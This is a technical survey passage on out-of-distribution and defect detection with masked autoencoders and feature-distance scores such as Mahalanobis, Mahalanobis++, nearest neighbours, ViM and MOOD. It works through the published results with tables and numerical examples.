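*MAEDAY* uses an ordinary MAE, pretrained on ImageNet, to detect defects in photographs of manufactured items. Its test set, MVTec, covers ten kinds of object and five textures. Schwartz and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each image, each time showing it a random quarter of the patches, and averaged the 32 maps of squared error. They used the largest value in the averaged map as the image's score. They included the errors on visible patches, which they found somewhat informative.

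Without any training on the products, the detector had an average AUROC of 88.9% on textures and 67.3% on objects. It reached 97.9% on metal grids but 43.6% on metal nuts, which is worse than guessing. Schwartz and colleagues explain that the visible parts of a texture show how the hidden parts should look.

Fine-tuning the MAE on a single flawless image raised its average over all products only from 74.5% to 76.0%. PatchCore, which compares the features of each patch with those of flawless images, reached 81.9% with the same image. The two methods failed on different products. On grids, PatchCore got 43.4% and the MAE 97.1%, while on carpet PatchCore got 99.1% and the MAE 72.3%. Combining the two methods gave 85.3%, compared with 82.2% for two combined PatchCore models, so reconstruction error contributed information that the feature distances lacked.

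This success does not carry over directly to new classes, because the parts of a photograph of a new class, such as a fox, are consistent with each other, whereas a scratch breaks the pattern around it.

Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues tested whole images from other datasets, using diffusion models trained only on ID images. With faces as the ID data and ImageNet as the OOD data, they got an AUROC of 99.1% with one inpainting per image. This is an easy, far-OOD test, and it used only 100 images from each dataset. On pairs of small-image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, their method had the highest average AUROC of the eight methods compared, though it was not the best on every pair.

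*Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) reports weak detection by the same method in its own experiments and concludes that it works mostly when the ID data are highly specialised, such as faces. The original results extend beyond such data, since the CIFAR datasets are not specialised. Specialisation should still help, because a model trained only on faces has little basis for completing an image of a fire hydrant, while one trained on varied photographs has learned to complete many kinds of object.

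### When the network reconstructs too well

A capable network may also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, a problem known as over-generalisation. Training lowers the error on ID images but does nothing to keep it high on other images. Much of what the network learns, such as how to extend an edge or continue a texture, applies to almost any photograph. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) likewise warn in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning, that expressive autoencoders can sometimes reconstruct OOD inputs with low error.

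Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *VAN-AD*, where they applied an MAE pretrained on ImageNet to time series such as sensor readings. They turned each window of readings into a greyscale image, with one row per variable and one column per time step, and masked it with two complementary checkerboards. In their example from server data, the MAE reconstructed normal and anomalous stretches similarly well, so both got low scores. This is an example of over-generalisation, because neither stretch resembles a photograph from ImageNet.

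They added two corrections. The first multiplies the reconstructed readings by the original window's standard deviation σ and adds the window's mean μ. The second adds a score from a normalizing flow (a model that estimates probability density) trained on reconstructions of normal data. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Dataset | Unmodified MAE | With rescaling | With density score | With both |
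|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalIt2 (people entering a building) | 75.9% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 61.0% | 75.5% | 58.8% | 76.2% |
| PSM (servers) | 63.5% | 71.7% | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| SWAN (space weather) | 52.4% | 70.1% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| PUMP (water pumps) | 80.9% | 46.6% | 93.5% | 93.7% |

Both corrections add something other than reconstruction error. PengYu Chen and colleagues standardise the readings first, so a typical normal window has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. Their analysis implies that if the MAE reconstructed a window perfectly, the mean squared error after rescaling would be

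$$\sigma^2\left[(1-\sigma)^2 + \mu^2\right]$$

This is 0 for a window with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4 if σ rises to 2. The rescaling therefore detects unusual variation in the window even when the reconstruction is good. But it misses a sensor stuck at an abnormal constant value, because σ is then 0 and so is the expression, whatever the value. Anomalies of this kind may explain why rescaling alone did so badly on PUMP, since PengYu Chen and colleagues note that it performs poorly on long anomalies that fill a whole window. On the last three datasets, the density score accounts for most of the improvement.

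Larger MAEs did slightly worse than the smallest one, which has 112 million parameters. PengYu Chen and colleagues suspect that larger models fit the details of natural images too closely. Another possible explanation is that larger models reconstruct anomalies better, and the results do not show which is right. The results also do not show how often an MAE over-generalises on photographs, but they do show that low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an input is familiar.

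### When the error tracks complexity

The error also depends on how much fine detail an image contains. A hidden patch of gravel is harder to fill in than a patch of clear sky, whatever class the image belongs to. Suppose a network can predict only the average colour of each patch. Its mean squared error is then the variance of the pixels within the patch. If that variance is 0.001 for sky and 0.05 for gravel, the gravel gets 50 times the error, even when the training set is full of gravel. An unfamiliar object against a plain background can therefore get a lower score than an ordinary ID image.

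The known evidence comes mainly from models that estimate the probability, or likelihood, of a whole image. Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues cite several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues, who found that such models sometimes give OOD images a higher likelihood than ID images. They also cite Serrà and colleagues, who observed that likelihood tends to fall as images become more complex. MAE does not estimate the likelihood of a whole image, so these findings do not prove that its error behaves the same way.

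The mathematics of surprisal nevertheless suggests a shared cause. Let p be the distribution of codes for a hidden patch in ID images, and p′ the distribution in OOD images. For a network that has learned p perfectly, the expected surprisal is the entropy H(p) on ID images and H(p′) + KL(p′‖p) on OOD images. Entropy measures how varied the codes are, and the KL term, which is never negative, measures how far p′ is from p. The difference between the two averages is

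$$\left[H(p') - H(p)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p)$$

Only the KL term measures novelty. The term in brackets measures complexity, and it is negative when OOD images are simpler than ID images.

For example, suppose ID patches are spread evenly over eight codes, while every OOD patch has the same one of those codes. Both groups have an average surprisal of log 8, or 2.08, although their distributions are very different. Now suppose half of the ID patches have that code and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven. The average surprisal is 1.67 for ID patches and 0.69 for OOD patches, so the score wrongly ranks the ID patches as more anomalous.

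Lixing Zhang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that anomalous samples have a higher expected surprisal than normal ones, which their theoretical limit on missed anomalies requires. They argue that the KL term dominates when the mask hides most of a sample, because the masked versions of normal and anomalous samples then look alike. But hiding more of an image does not make its hidden content more varied. In the example with eight codes, the problem remains even though the mask hides everything.

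One remedy is to subtract an estimate of the image's complexity from its score. Serrà and colleagues use the size of the compressed image, since simpler images compress to smaller files in formats such as PNG. In an invented example, a model needs 3.0 bits per pixel value to encode an ID photograph and 2.0 for a simple OOD image, while the PNG files take 5.0 and 2.5. The unadjusted score makes the OOD image look more familiar. Subtracting the PNG size gives −2.0 for the ID photograph and −0.5 for the OOD image, which now correctly has the higher score. A pixel error in other units would need a conversion factor before the subtraction.

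Another possible remedy is to rescale every patch to the same contrast, as He and colleagues do for MAE's training targets. A busy patch then no longer gets a large error just because its contrast is high. However, rescaling also amplifies the faint noise in plain patches, such as clear sky, to that same contrast. No network can predict this noise, so plain patches could get some of the largest errors.

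The defect results do not show whether MAE has this problem on new classes, because photographs of a product are about equally complex whether or not it has a defect. A developer can check by scoring the images by compressed file size alone. If the masked score separates ID from OOD images no better than file size does, it may be measuring little besides complexity.

### Scaling the errors of a feature autoencoder

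An autoencoder can reconstruct an image's features instead of its pixels. This removes some irrelevant detail, but the errors still need a sensible scale. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) argue in *MaRS* that earlier detectors of this kind did poorly because they added up the errors in the wrong way.

Their method takes a feature vector z from a frozen encoder. A small autoencoder learns to compress the vectors of ID images to 128 numbers and to reconstruct them as ẑ. There is no masking. The residual is r = z − ẑ, and the usual score is its squared length. MaRS instead computes

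$$S_{\text{MaRS}}(x) = r^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} r$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals on ID images. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction.

Suppose the ID residuals have two uncorrelated components, with variances of 0.09 and 0.0025. One image has the residual (0.3, 0.3) and another has (0.42, 0). Their squared lengths are almost equal, at 0.18 and 0.176. The scaled scores are

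$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.09} + \frac{0.3^2}{0.0025} = 37 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.42^2}{0.09} + 0 = 1.96$$

When the errors of ID images are centred on zero, these images average 2 on this scale because each of the two components contributes an average of 1. The second image is therefore ordinary, while the first has an error of six standard deviations in a direction that the autoencoder normally reconstructs accurately.

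Di Salvo and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in real features. On microscope images of cells, fewer than a third of the directions accounted for over 90% of the variance of the ID residuals. For each direction, they divided the average squared residual of OOD images by that of ID images. This ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

The experiments covered three types of medical image and mainly used a small vision transformer trained on labels. The microscope images came from MIDOG, a collection of tumour-cell images, with separate tests for new scanners, for other cancers and species, and for unrelated cell images. For X-rays, adults' chests were ID and children's were OOD. For skin images, one broad group of lesions was ID and another was OOD, with only 1,535 training images. In the scanner and X-ray tests, a change of appearance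 counts as OOD, whereas in most of the benchmarks discussed earlier, a detector should accept it.

The table gives AUROC averaged over three runs. "Linear residual" measures how far an image's features are from a flat subspace fitted to the in-distribution features, and Mahalanobis++ measures how far they are from the class means.

| Score | New scanners | Other cancers and species | Unrelated cells | X-rays | Skin | Average |
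|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 46.7% | 48.9% | 62.7% | 71.6% | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Autoencoder, squared length | 86.5% | 77.8% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% | 81.6% |
| Linear residual | 92.1% | 82.9% | 100.0% | 92.9% | 57.3% | 85.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.6% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 93.1% | 57.2% | 85.3% |
| MaRS | 93.4% | 83.4% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |

The second and last rows use the same type of autoencoder, so the 4.4-point difference between them is good evidence that the scaling matters. MaRS leads the simpler linear residual by only one point. Di Salvo and colleagues report that its 0.7-point lead over Mahalanobis++ is statistically significant, but their test overstates the evidence. Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in every run, and the test counts each of its five results three times. The practical advantage of MaRS over Mahalanobis++ may be that it needs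 no class labels. It also beat Mahalanobis++ in almost all of the further X-ray and skin tests, which included the self-supervised encoder DINOv3.

On the skin images, all nine scores in the study were below 60%, including those that did well elsewhere. The small training set may be partly responsible. The frozen encoder may also represent the two groups of lesions too similarly, in which case no scaling of the residuals could separate them.

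## Scoring an image by its distance from the training features

A detector can also score an image from its features, without reconstructing anything. The best-known detectors based on masked image modelling, by Li and colleagues, do this. They discard the part of the network that predicts hidden patches (a decoder in MAE, a softmax layer in BEiT) and keep the encoder, so masked training affects the score only through the features. Test images are not masked, so the encoder runs only once on each.

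### The procedure

The scores below differ in how they describe the training features, but the steps are the same:

1. Pass the ID training images through the encoder and record a feature vector z for each. With ViT-Base, z has 768 numbers.
2. Fit a description of these vectors, such as their mean and spread.
3. Pass the test image through the same encoder and compute how badly its vector fits the description.
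4. Compare the result with a threshold set on held-out ID images.

Setting the threshold on training images would again make it too low. After fine-tuning, their features often lie closer to the class means than the features of new images do, and in a nearest-neighbour search each training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

Most detectors use only the encoder's final features. Wang and colleagues added features from earlier layers to a Mahalanobis score on BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, which lowered the average AUROC from 86.6% to 56%.

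### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance from the mean treats every direction alike, while Mahalanobis distance, which MaRS applies to reconstruction errors, allows for the usual spread in each. Suppose the training features have two uncorrelated components, with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared distances of the points (4, 0) and (0, 2) are

$$\frac{4^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

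The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, at 2 units compared with 4 for the first. But it is four standard deviations away along its direction, while the first is two along its own.

Real features are correlated, so the general formula needs a covariance matrix. The class-wise version, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses labelled ID images to compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class c and one covariance matrix that all the classes share:

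$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^{\top}$$

Here N is the number of training images and $y_i$ is the label of image i. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{class}}(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Without labels, one can fit a single mean μ and covariance to all the features. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, write this as

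$$S_{\text{global}}(x) = (z - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma_{\text{global}}^{-1} (z - \mu), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^{\top} + \lambda I$$

where the small positive constant λ keeps the matrix invertible.

The label-free version can miss an OOD image whose features fall between the known classes, even when the class-wise version gives it a high score. Suppose the features are single numbers, and two equally common classes have means of −5 and 5, each with a variance of 1. A test feature of 0 is five standard deviations from both class means, so its class-wise score is 25. The overall mean is also 0, so its label-free score is 0, the lowest possible.

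A third version, the relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues, subtracts the label-free score from the class-wise one. This removes deviations from the ID data as a whole and leaves deviations from particular classes. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the relative distance improved on the class-wise score for most encoders, especially those not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

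### When the covariance is poorly estimated

If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of Σ and $\lambda_i$ the variances along them, the squared distance to a class mean is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(u_i^{\top}(z - \mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where d is the number of features. Averaged over the training images and their own classes, every direction contributes exactly 1 to this sum, however little the features vary along it. An error in a tiny variance therefore matters as much as an error in a large one. If the true variance is 0.25 but a small sample gives 0.01, an ordinary deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the score instead of 1.

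With very few images, the inverse does not exist at all. The shared covariance of C classes has at most N − C directions with any variance. Five images from each of ten classes give at most 40 such directions out of 768. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) warns that the estimate is already unstable when the number of dimensions is not far below the number of samples. It uses a remedy called shrinkage, which mixes the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

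$$\Sigma_\rho = (1 - \rho)\,\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\, I$$

The fraction is the average variance. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the average is 2.125, and setting ρ = 0.1 changes the variances to 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distance of (0, 2) then falls from 16 to 9.1, while the squared distance of (4, 0) barely changes.

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes the same problem in text. Detection was poor with five training examples per class, when the covariance was estimated from only 60 data points. The paper attributes this partly to the covariance estimate, because the features could still separate familiar from unfamiliar requests.

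Another remedy is to drop the directions with the least variance. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) keep only enough directions to account for 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over many directions. They argue that a general encoder has many features that a new dataset hardly uses, and that Mahalanobis distance magnifies the noise in them. On three CLIP encoders, their version beat both ordinary distance and full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 average results.

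Dropping the low-variance directions can also remove useful information. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the low-variance directions gave most of the detection performance. For some other encoders, a few high-variance directions were enough. The ID variances alone do not show whether a low-variance direction contains only noise or is where OOD images differ most.

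### When feature lengths vary: Mahalanobis++

Class-wise Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced many of the method's failures to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary much more than these assumptions allow.

Gaussian vectors with many components have nearly constant length. If 1,024 independent components have mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7. But Müller and Hein found that the feature vectors of SwinV2-B, a transformer whose feature vectors have 1,024 components, varied widely in length both within and between classes. Longer feature vectors got higher OOD scores whether the image was ID or OOD, so the score missed OOD images with short feature vectors.

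The effect of feature length was tested by rescaling the features of OOD images and leaving the ID features unchanged. At twice the original length, the detector detected every OOD image. At about half the original length, it accepted them all as ID, and it did the same when their features were all zero.

An invented example shows how a zero vector can score as familiar. Suppose the features are single numbers, with one class at 10 (standard deviation 3) and an equally common class at 2 (standard deviation 0.6). The first class, whose features are longer, inflates the shared variance to (9 + 0.36)/2 = 4.68. The squared distance from 0 to the second class is then 4/4.68, or 0.85, which is ordinary for a training image. With the second class's own variance, it would be 4/0.36, or 11.1.

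The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length,

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

and then compute the class means, the covariance and the score from the normalised vectors. Müller and Hein call this Mahalanobis++. They tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 for four of the networks and for all 44.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
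|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 35.0% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with CLIP | 42.2% | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 46.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Average of 44 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers trained with "augreg", a combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already varied little, which supports the diagnosis. Normalisation also fixed failures on supposedly easy inputs, such as synthetic noise and images of a single colour, whose features are often short. Of 17 such tests, the ordinary score failed 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with the CLIP network, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

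ConvNeXt V2 is a convolutional network designed for pretraining as a masked autoencoder. The version in the table was also trained with labels on ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-1K, so its good result cannot be credited to masking alone.

Full normalisation discards length entirely, which may be more than some encoders need. Janiak and colleagues divide by a power of the length instead:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}$$

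Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 9 and 4 become vectors of length 3 and 2, which reduces the difference in length without removing it. The best value depends on the encoder and the dataset. Janiak and colleagues choose β using only the geometry of the ID features, and report that this usually beats both β = 0 and β = 1.

### Distance to the nearest training features

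The Gaussian assumption is unnecessary if the detector keeps the training features themselves. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, normalise all the features to length one, compute the distance from the test feature to every training feature, and take the k-th smallest:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest training feature. The score needs no labels but still responds to gaps between classes. In the earlier example with classes at −5 and 5, a feature of 0 is far from almost every training feature, even though it lies at their mean. This example omits normalisation because it would reduce single numbers to their signs.

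The distance is an inverse measure of density. If the sphere on which the normalised features lie has m − 1 dimensions, n training features give a density of roughly

$$\hat p(\hat z) = \frac{k}{n\, c\, S_{\text{kNN}}(x)^{m-1}}$$

with a constant c for the volume of a unit ball. Sun and colleagues use this to show that thresholding the distance is the same as thresholding an estimate of the probability of being ID. Their proof assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where ID features are rare, which real OOD images need not satisfy.

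A larger k makes the score less sensitive to individual unusual training images. Sun and colleagues chose k by validation, using 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features and reduced k to 10, the average FPR95 hardly changed, at 54.3% compared with 54.7%.

The ordinary Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 87.4% on the same ImageNet classifier. With CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours also had a lower average FPR95, 29.2% against 37.9%, but Mahalanobis distance was much better on house numbers. Part of the average advantage probably comes from normalisation, which the ordinary Mahalanobis score lacks. Without normalisation, the FPR95 of nearest neighbours was about 61 points higher on an ImageNet network trained with a contrastive loss. On a ResNet-50 trained with the same kind of loss, Müller and Hein found an FPR95 of 47.0% for nearest neighbours,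 95.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis and 44.5% for Mahalanobis++. Across all 44 networks they tested, nearest neighbours averaged 48.9%, well behind Mahalanobis++.

The two groups also disagree about feature length. Sun and colleagues report that ID features are longer than OOD features, but Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images often have longer features than ID images, while noise images tend to have shorter ones. Length alone is therefore an unreliable score for an ordinary pretrained encoder.

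### The subspace residual

Training features usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The residual score fits a flat subspace to the directions with the most variation and measures how far a new feature lies outside it. Wang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $Z^{\top}Z$, where each row of Z is a training feature, and use the D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues to span the principal subspace. If the remaining eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix R, the score is

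$$S_{\text{res}}(x) = \lVert R^{\top} z \rVert = \sqrt{z^{\top} R R^{\top} z}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the principal subspace is the horizontal axis, where the variance is 4. The point (4, 0) has a residual of 0, and (0, 2) has a residual of 2. Because the residual ignores position within the subspace, the point (100, 0) also has a residual of 0, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2,500.

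The residual also relies on the low-variance directions that ReMaD removes, but it is computed without dividing by their variances, so it does not magnify the noise in them. Wang and colleagues use D = 512 for the vision transformer and D = 1,000 for BiT, and found that performance changed little over a wide range of values. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also treats the two parts of the feature space differently. It corrects a covariance distorted by unusual training images, but only in the residual space, to protect class information in the principal subspace.

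### ViM: adding the residual to the logits

The residual does not show which class an image resembles, and the logits may not show that its features are unusual. Virtual-logit matching (ViM), the method of Wang and colleagues, combines the two. It treats "OOD" as an extra class whose logit is the scaled residual:

$$f_0 = \alpha\, \lVert R^{\top} z \rVert$$

The constant α makes the average virtual logit on training images equal to their average maximum logit. If the maximum logit averages 6 and the residual averages 2, then α = 3. The ViM score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

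$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{f_0}}{e^{f_0} + \sum_{j} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose an image has logits (5, 1, 0). With α = 3, a residual of 1 gives a virtual logit of 3 and a residual of 2 gives one of 6. The scores are

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^5 + e^1 + e^0} = 0.12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^5 + e^1 + e^0} = 0.73$$

Softmax confidence is 0.976 in both cases because it uses only the original three logits. By construction, a typical training image has a virtual logit close to its largest ordinary logit. It can therefore have a ViM score near a half, so the score is not the probability that an image is OOD.

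An equivalent form shows how ViM is related to energy. Dividing the score by one minus itself cancels the denominators, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{S_{\text{ViM}}(x)}{1 - S_{\text{ViM}}(x)} = \alpha\, \lVert R^{\top} z \rVert - \log \sum_{j} e^{f_j}$$

The left side increases with the ViM score, so both rank images in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95. In the example, the values are 3 − 5.02 = −2.02 and 6 − 5.02 = 0.98. The second term on the right, including its minus sign, is the energy score. ViM therefore adds the scaled residual to the energy, so two images with identical logits can get different scores.

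This helps most when the logits lose information about the features. BiT has more features than ImageNet-1K has classes, so some changes in the features don't affect any logit. ViT-Base has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so in general the logits determine the features, although energy still reduces the logits to one number. This may be one reason why average AUROC improved much more over energy on BiT (from 78.5% to 90.9%) than on ViT-Base (from 94.9% to 96.2%), though ViT-Base also had less room to improve.

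### Small residuals on unfamiliar species

The table gives the AUROC on BiT for each of the four OOD datasets that Wang and colleagues used. OpenImage-O is a varied, hand-checked collection of photographs, iNaturalist shows species of living things, and ImageNet-O contains images selected because they fool detectors.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
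| Energy | 84.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% |
| Residual | 80.6% | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.1% | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% |

The residual is excellent on textures, where it averaged 8.16, but weak on iNaturalist, where it averaged only 4.65, the smallest of the four. A likely explanation is that an unfamiliar plant has leaves and petals much like those in the training images, so its features stay near the principal subspace. The plant differs in how it combines features inside that subspace, which the residual does not measure.

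ViM still did better on iNaturalist than either of its two parts, but two scores that do not use the residual beat it, the better of which reached 93.0%. The residual's weakness on iNaturalist depends on the encoder. With the vision transformer, pretrained on the much broader ImageNet-21k, the residual alone reached 98.6%.

### Requirements and costs

| Score | Class labels | Classifier | Stored after fitting |
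|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Yes | No | One mean per class and a covariance matrix |
| Label-free Mahalanobis | No | No | One mean and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | No | No | All training features, or a sample |
| Residual | No | Optional | The directions outside the subspace |
| ViM | Only to train the classifier | Yes | The same directions and α |

The residual does not require a classifier. Wang and colleagues use the classifier's weights to choose the origin of the feature space, but one could use the mean of the training features instead.

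A covariance matrix for ViT-Base features has about 590,000 numbers. The features of 1.2 million ImageNet images contain about 920 million numbers, which take up 3.7 gigabytes at four bytes each. A 1% sample takes up 37 megabytes. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per image for softmax confidence, 10.3 for nearest neighbours with all the training features, and 7.0 for nearest neighbours with a 1% sample.

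Their time for class-wise Mahalanobis distance was 35.8 milliseconds, and Wang and colleagues also say it requires a lot of computation. The method itself may not need that much time, because Mahalanobis distance equals ordinary distance after a fixed linear transformation of the features, as Bolluyt and Comaniciu note. If the class means are transformed in advance, each test image needs one matrix multiplication and 1,000 ordinary distances. With 768 features, this is about 1.4 million multiplications, compared with roughly 17 billion in the encoder. ViM adds about as much computation as the classifier's last layer.

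Choosing between the scores without OOD images is harder than computing them. Classification accuracy is a poor guide. Janiak and colleagues found that an encoder more than ten points more accurate than another did not necessarily detect OOD images better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier predict a shortlist of scores from how tightly a network's training features cluster by class. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional network and applied it to another. Compared with always using the strongest single score, using the best score on each shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55–80%. However, a developer without OOD images would not know which score on the shortlist was best.

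## How much of the result comes from labelled fine-tuning

MOOD (masked image modelling for OOD detection), a 2023 detector by Li and colleagues, reached an average AUROC of 99.7% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. But its encoder had two rounds of training on labelled images after the masked stage, so this figure alone does not show how much masked training contributed. Results with some stages left out are more informative.

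### The four stages

MOOD works as follows:

1. Pretrain a vision transformer by MIM on ImageNet-21k. Li and colleagues took the encoder released with BEiT, which learned to predict DALL-E codes.
2. Train the encoder to classify ImageNet-21k images, using their labels. This stage is called intermediate fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tune the encoder again to classify the ID images, for example into the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
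4. Compute the features of the ID training images and score each test image by its Mahalanobis distance from them.

The published algorithm uses the label-free version of the distance, so labels affect the score only through the encoder.

MOOD's encoder is a ViT-Large with 24 blocks, 1,024 features and about 300 million parameters. It has three and a half times as many parameters as ViT-Base, which matters when comparing MOOD with other detectors.

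### Results with stages left out

The table gives the AUROC averaged over three OOD datasets for each CIFAR dataset and over seven for ImageNet-30, which has 39,000 training images in 30 ImageNet classes.

| Training before scoring | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining only | 74.5% | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| Masked pretraining and ImageNet-21k labels | 93.1% | 78.2% | 98.5% |
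| Masked pretraining and ID labels | 97.0% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| All stages | 99.7% | 97.0% | 98.9% |

Three of these averages differ from those printed in the paper, which do not match the individual results beside them. The paper gives 68.2% instead of 78.2%, 98.2% instead of 98.5%, and 92.9% instead of 93.7%.

With masked pretraining alone, detection on ImageNet-30 was close to guessing. The CIFAR averages look better mainly because of LSUN, a dataset of scenes, on which the AUROC was 98.5% for CIFAR-10 and 96.0% for CIFAR-100. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that the widely used resized version of LSUN has artefacts from faulty resizing, which make it easy to detect from simple image statistics. MOOD's tests seem to use this version. Without LSUN, the averages fall to about 63% for CIFAR-10 and 45% for CIFAR-100.

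Some results were well below 50%. With ImageNet-30 as the ID data, the AUROC for photographs of flowers was 28.6%, so flowers usually lay closer to the ID mean than ID test images did. This can happen when the OOD images vary less than the ID images. Suppose the ID features have a variance of 1 in each of 1,024 uncorrelated directions, so that ID images have an average squared distance of 1,024. If the flower features have a variance of 0.5 and a mean 0.5 away from the ID mean in every direction, their average is

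$$1{,}024 \times (0.5 + 0.5^2) = 768$$

The flowers then form a separate group and still look more familiar than the ID images. This explanation of the actual result is a guess, but the 30 ID classes are certainly more varied than a collection of flowers.

Most of the improvement over masked pretraining came with training on labels. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the ID labels accounts for 22.5 of the 25.2 points between the first and last rows. On ImageNet-30, the ImageNet-21k labels account for 47.4 of the 47.8 points. The ImageNet-21k labels also cover the ID classes, which probably explains why fine-tuning on the ID set then added only 0.4 points.

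On the hardest pair, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, masked pretraining alone gave an AUROC of 42.2%. Adding fine-tuning on ImageNet-21k labels raised this to 62.0%, fine-tuning on ID labels raised it to 83.7%, and using both sets of labels raised it to 98.3%.

### Comparing pretraining tasks

The stage results show that masked pretraining is not enough by itself. To test whether it helps at all, Li and colleagues compared it with pretraining on labels and with the contrastive method MoCo v3.

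| Pretraining task | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 98.5% | 86.7% | 98.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 93.6% | 75.8% | 86.0% |
| Masked image modelling | 99.7% | 97.0% | 98.9% |

The masked encoder's results come from the version trained with all stages, including labelled training on ImageNet-21k. Comparing it with classification therefore roughly compares that labelled training with and without a masked stage first. The masked stage is associated with a gain of 10.3 points on CIFAR-100, 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet-30. On ImageNet-30, classification did better on three of the seven OOD datasets (dogs, pets and food).

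More than half of MOOD's gain on CIFAR-100 comes from one dataset, SVHN, where the classification baseline reached only 78.0% and MOOD's masked encoder reached 96.5%. That baseline seems too weak. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) had also pretrained a transformer on ImageNet-21k labels, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. They got 97.8% on SVHN, slightly more than MOOD. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, they got 96.2%, compared with 93.5% for the classification baseline and 98.3% for MOOD.

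Fort and colleagues' network combines a transformer with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, so Li and colleagues conclude from that last comparison that a good pretraining task makes a larger network unnecessary. But that transformer is a ViT-Base and MOOD uses the larger ViT-Large, so size could account for some of the two-point difference.

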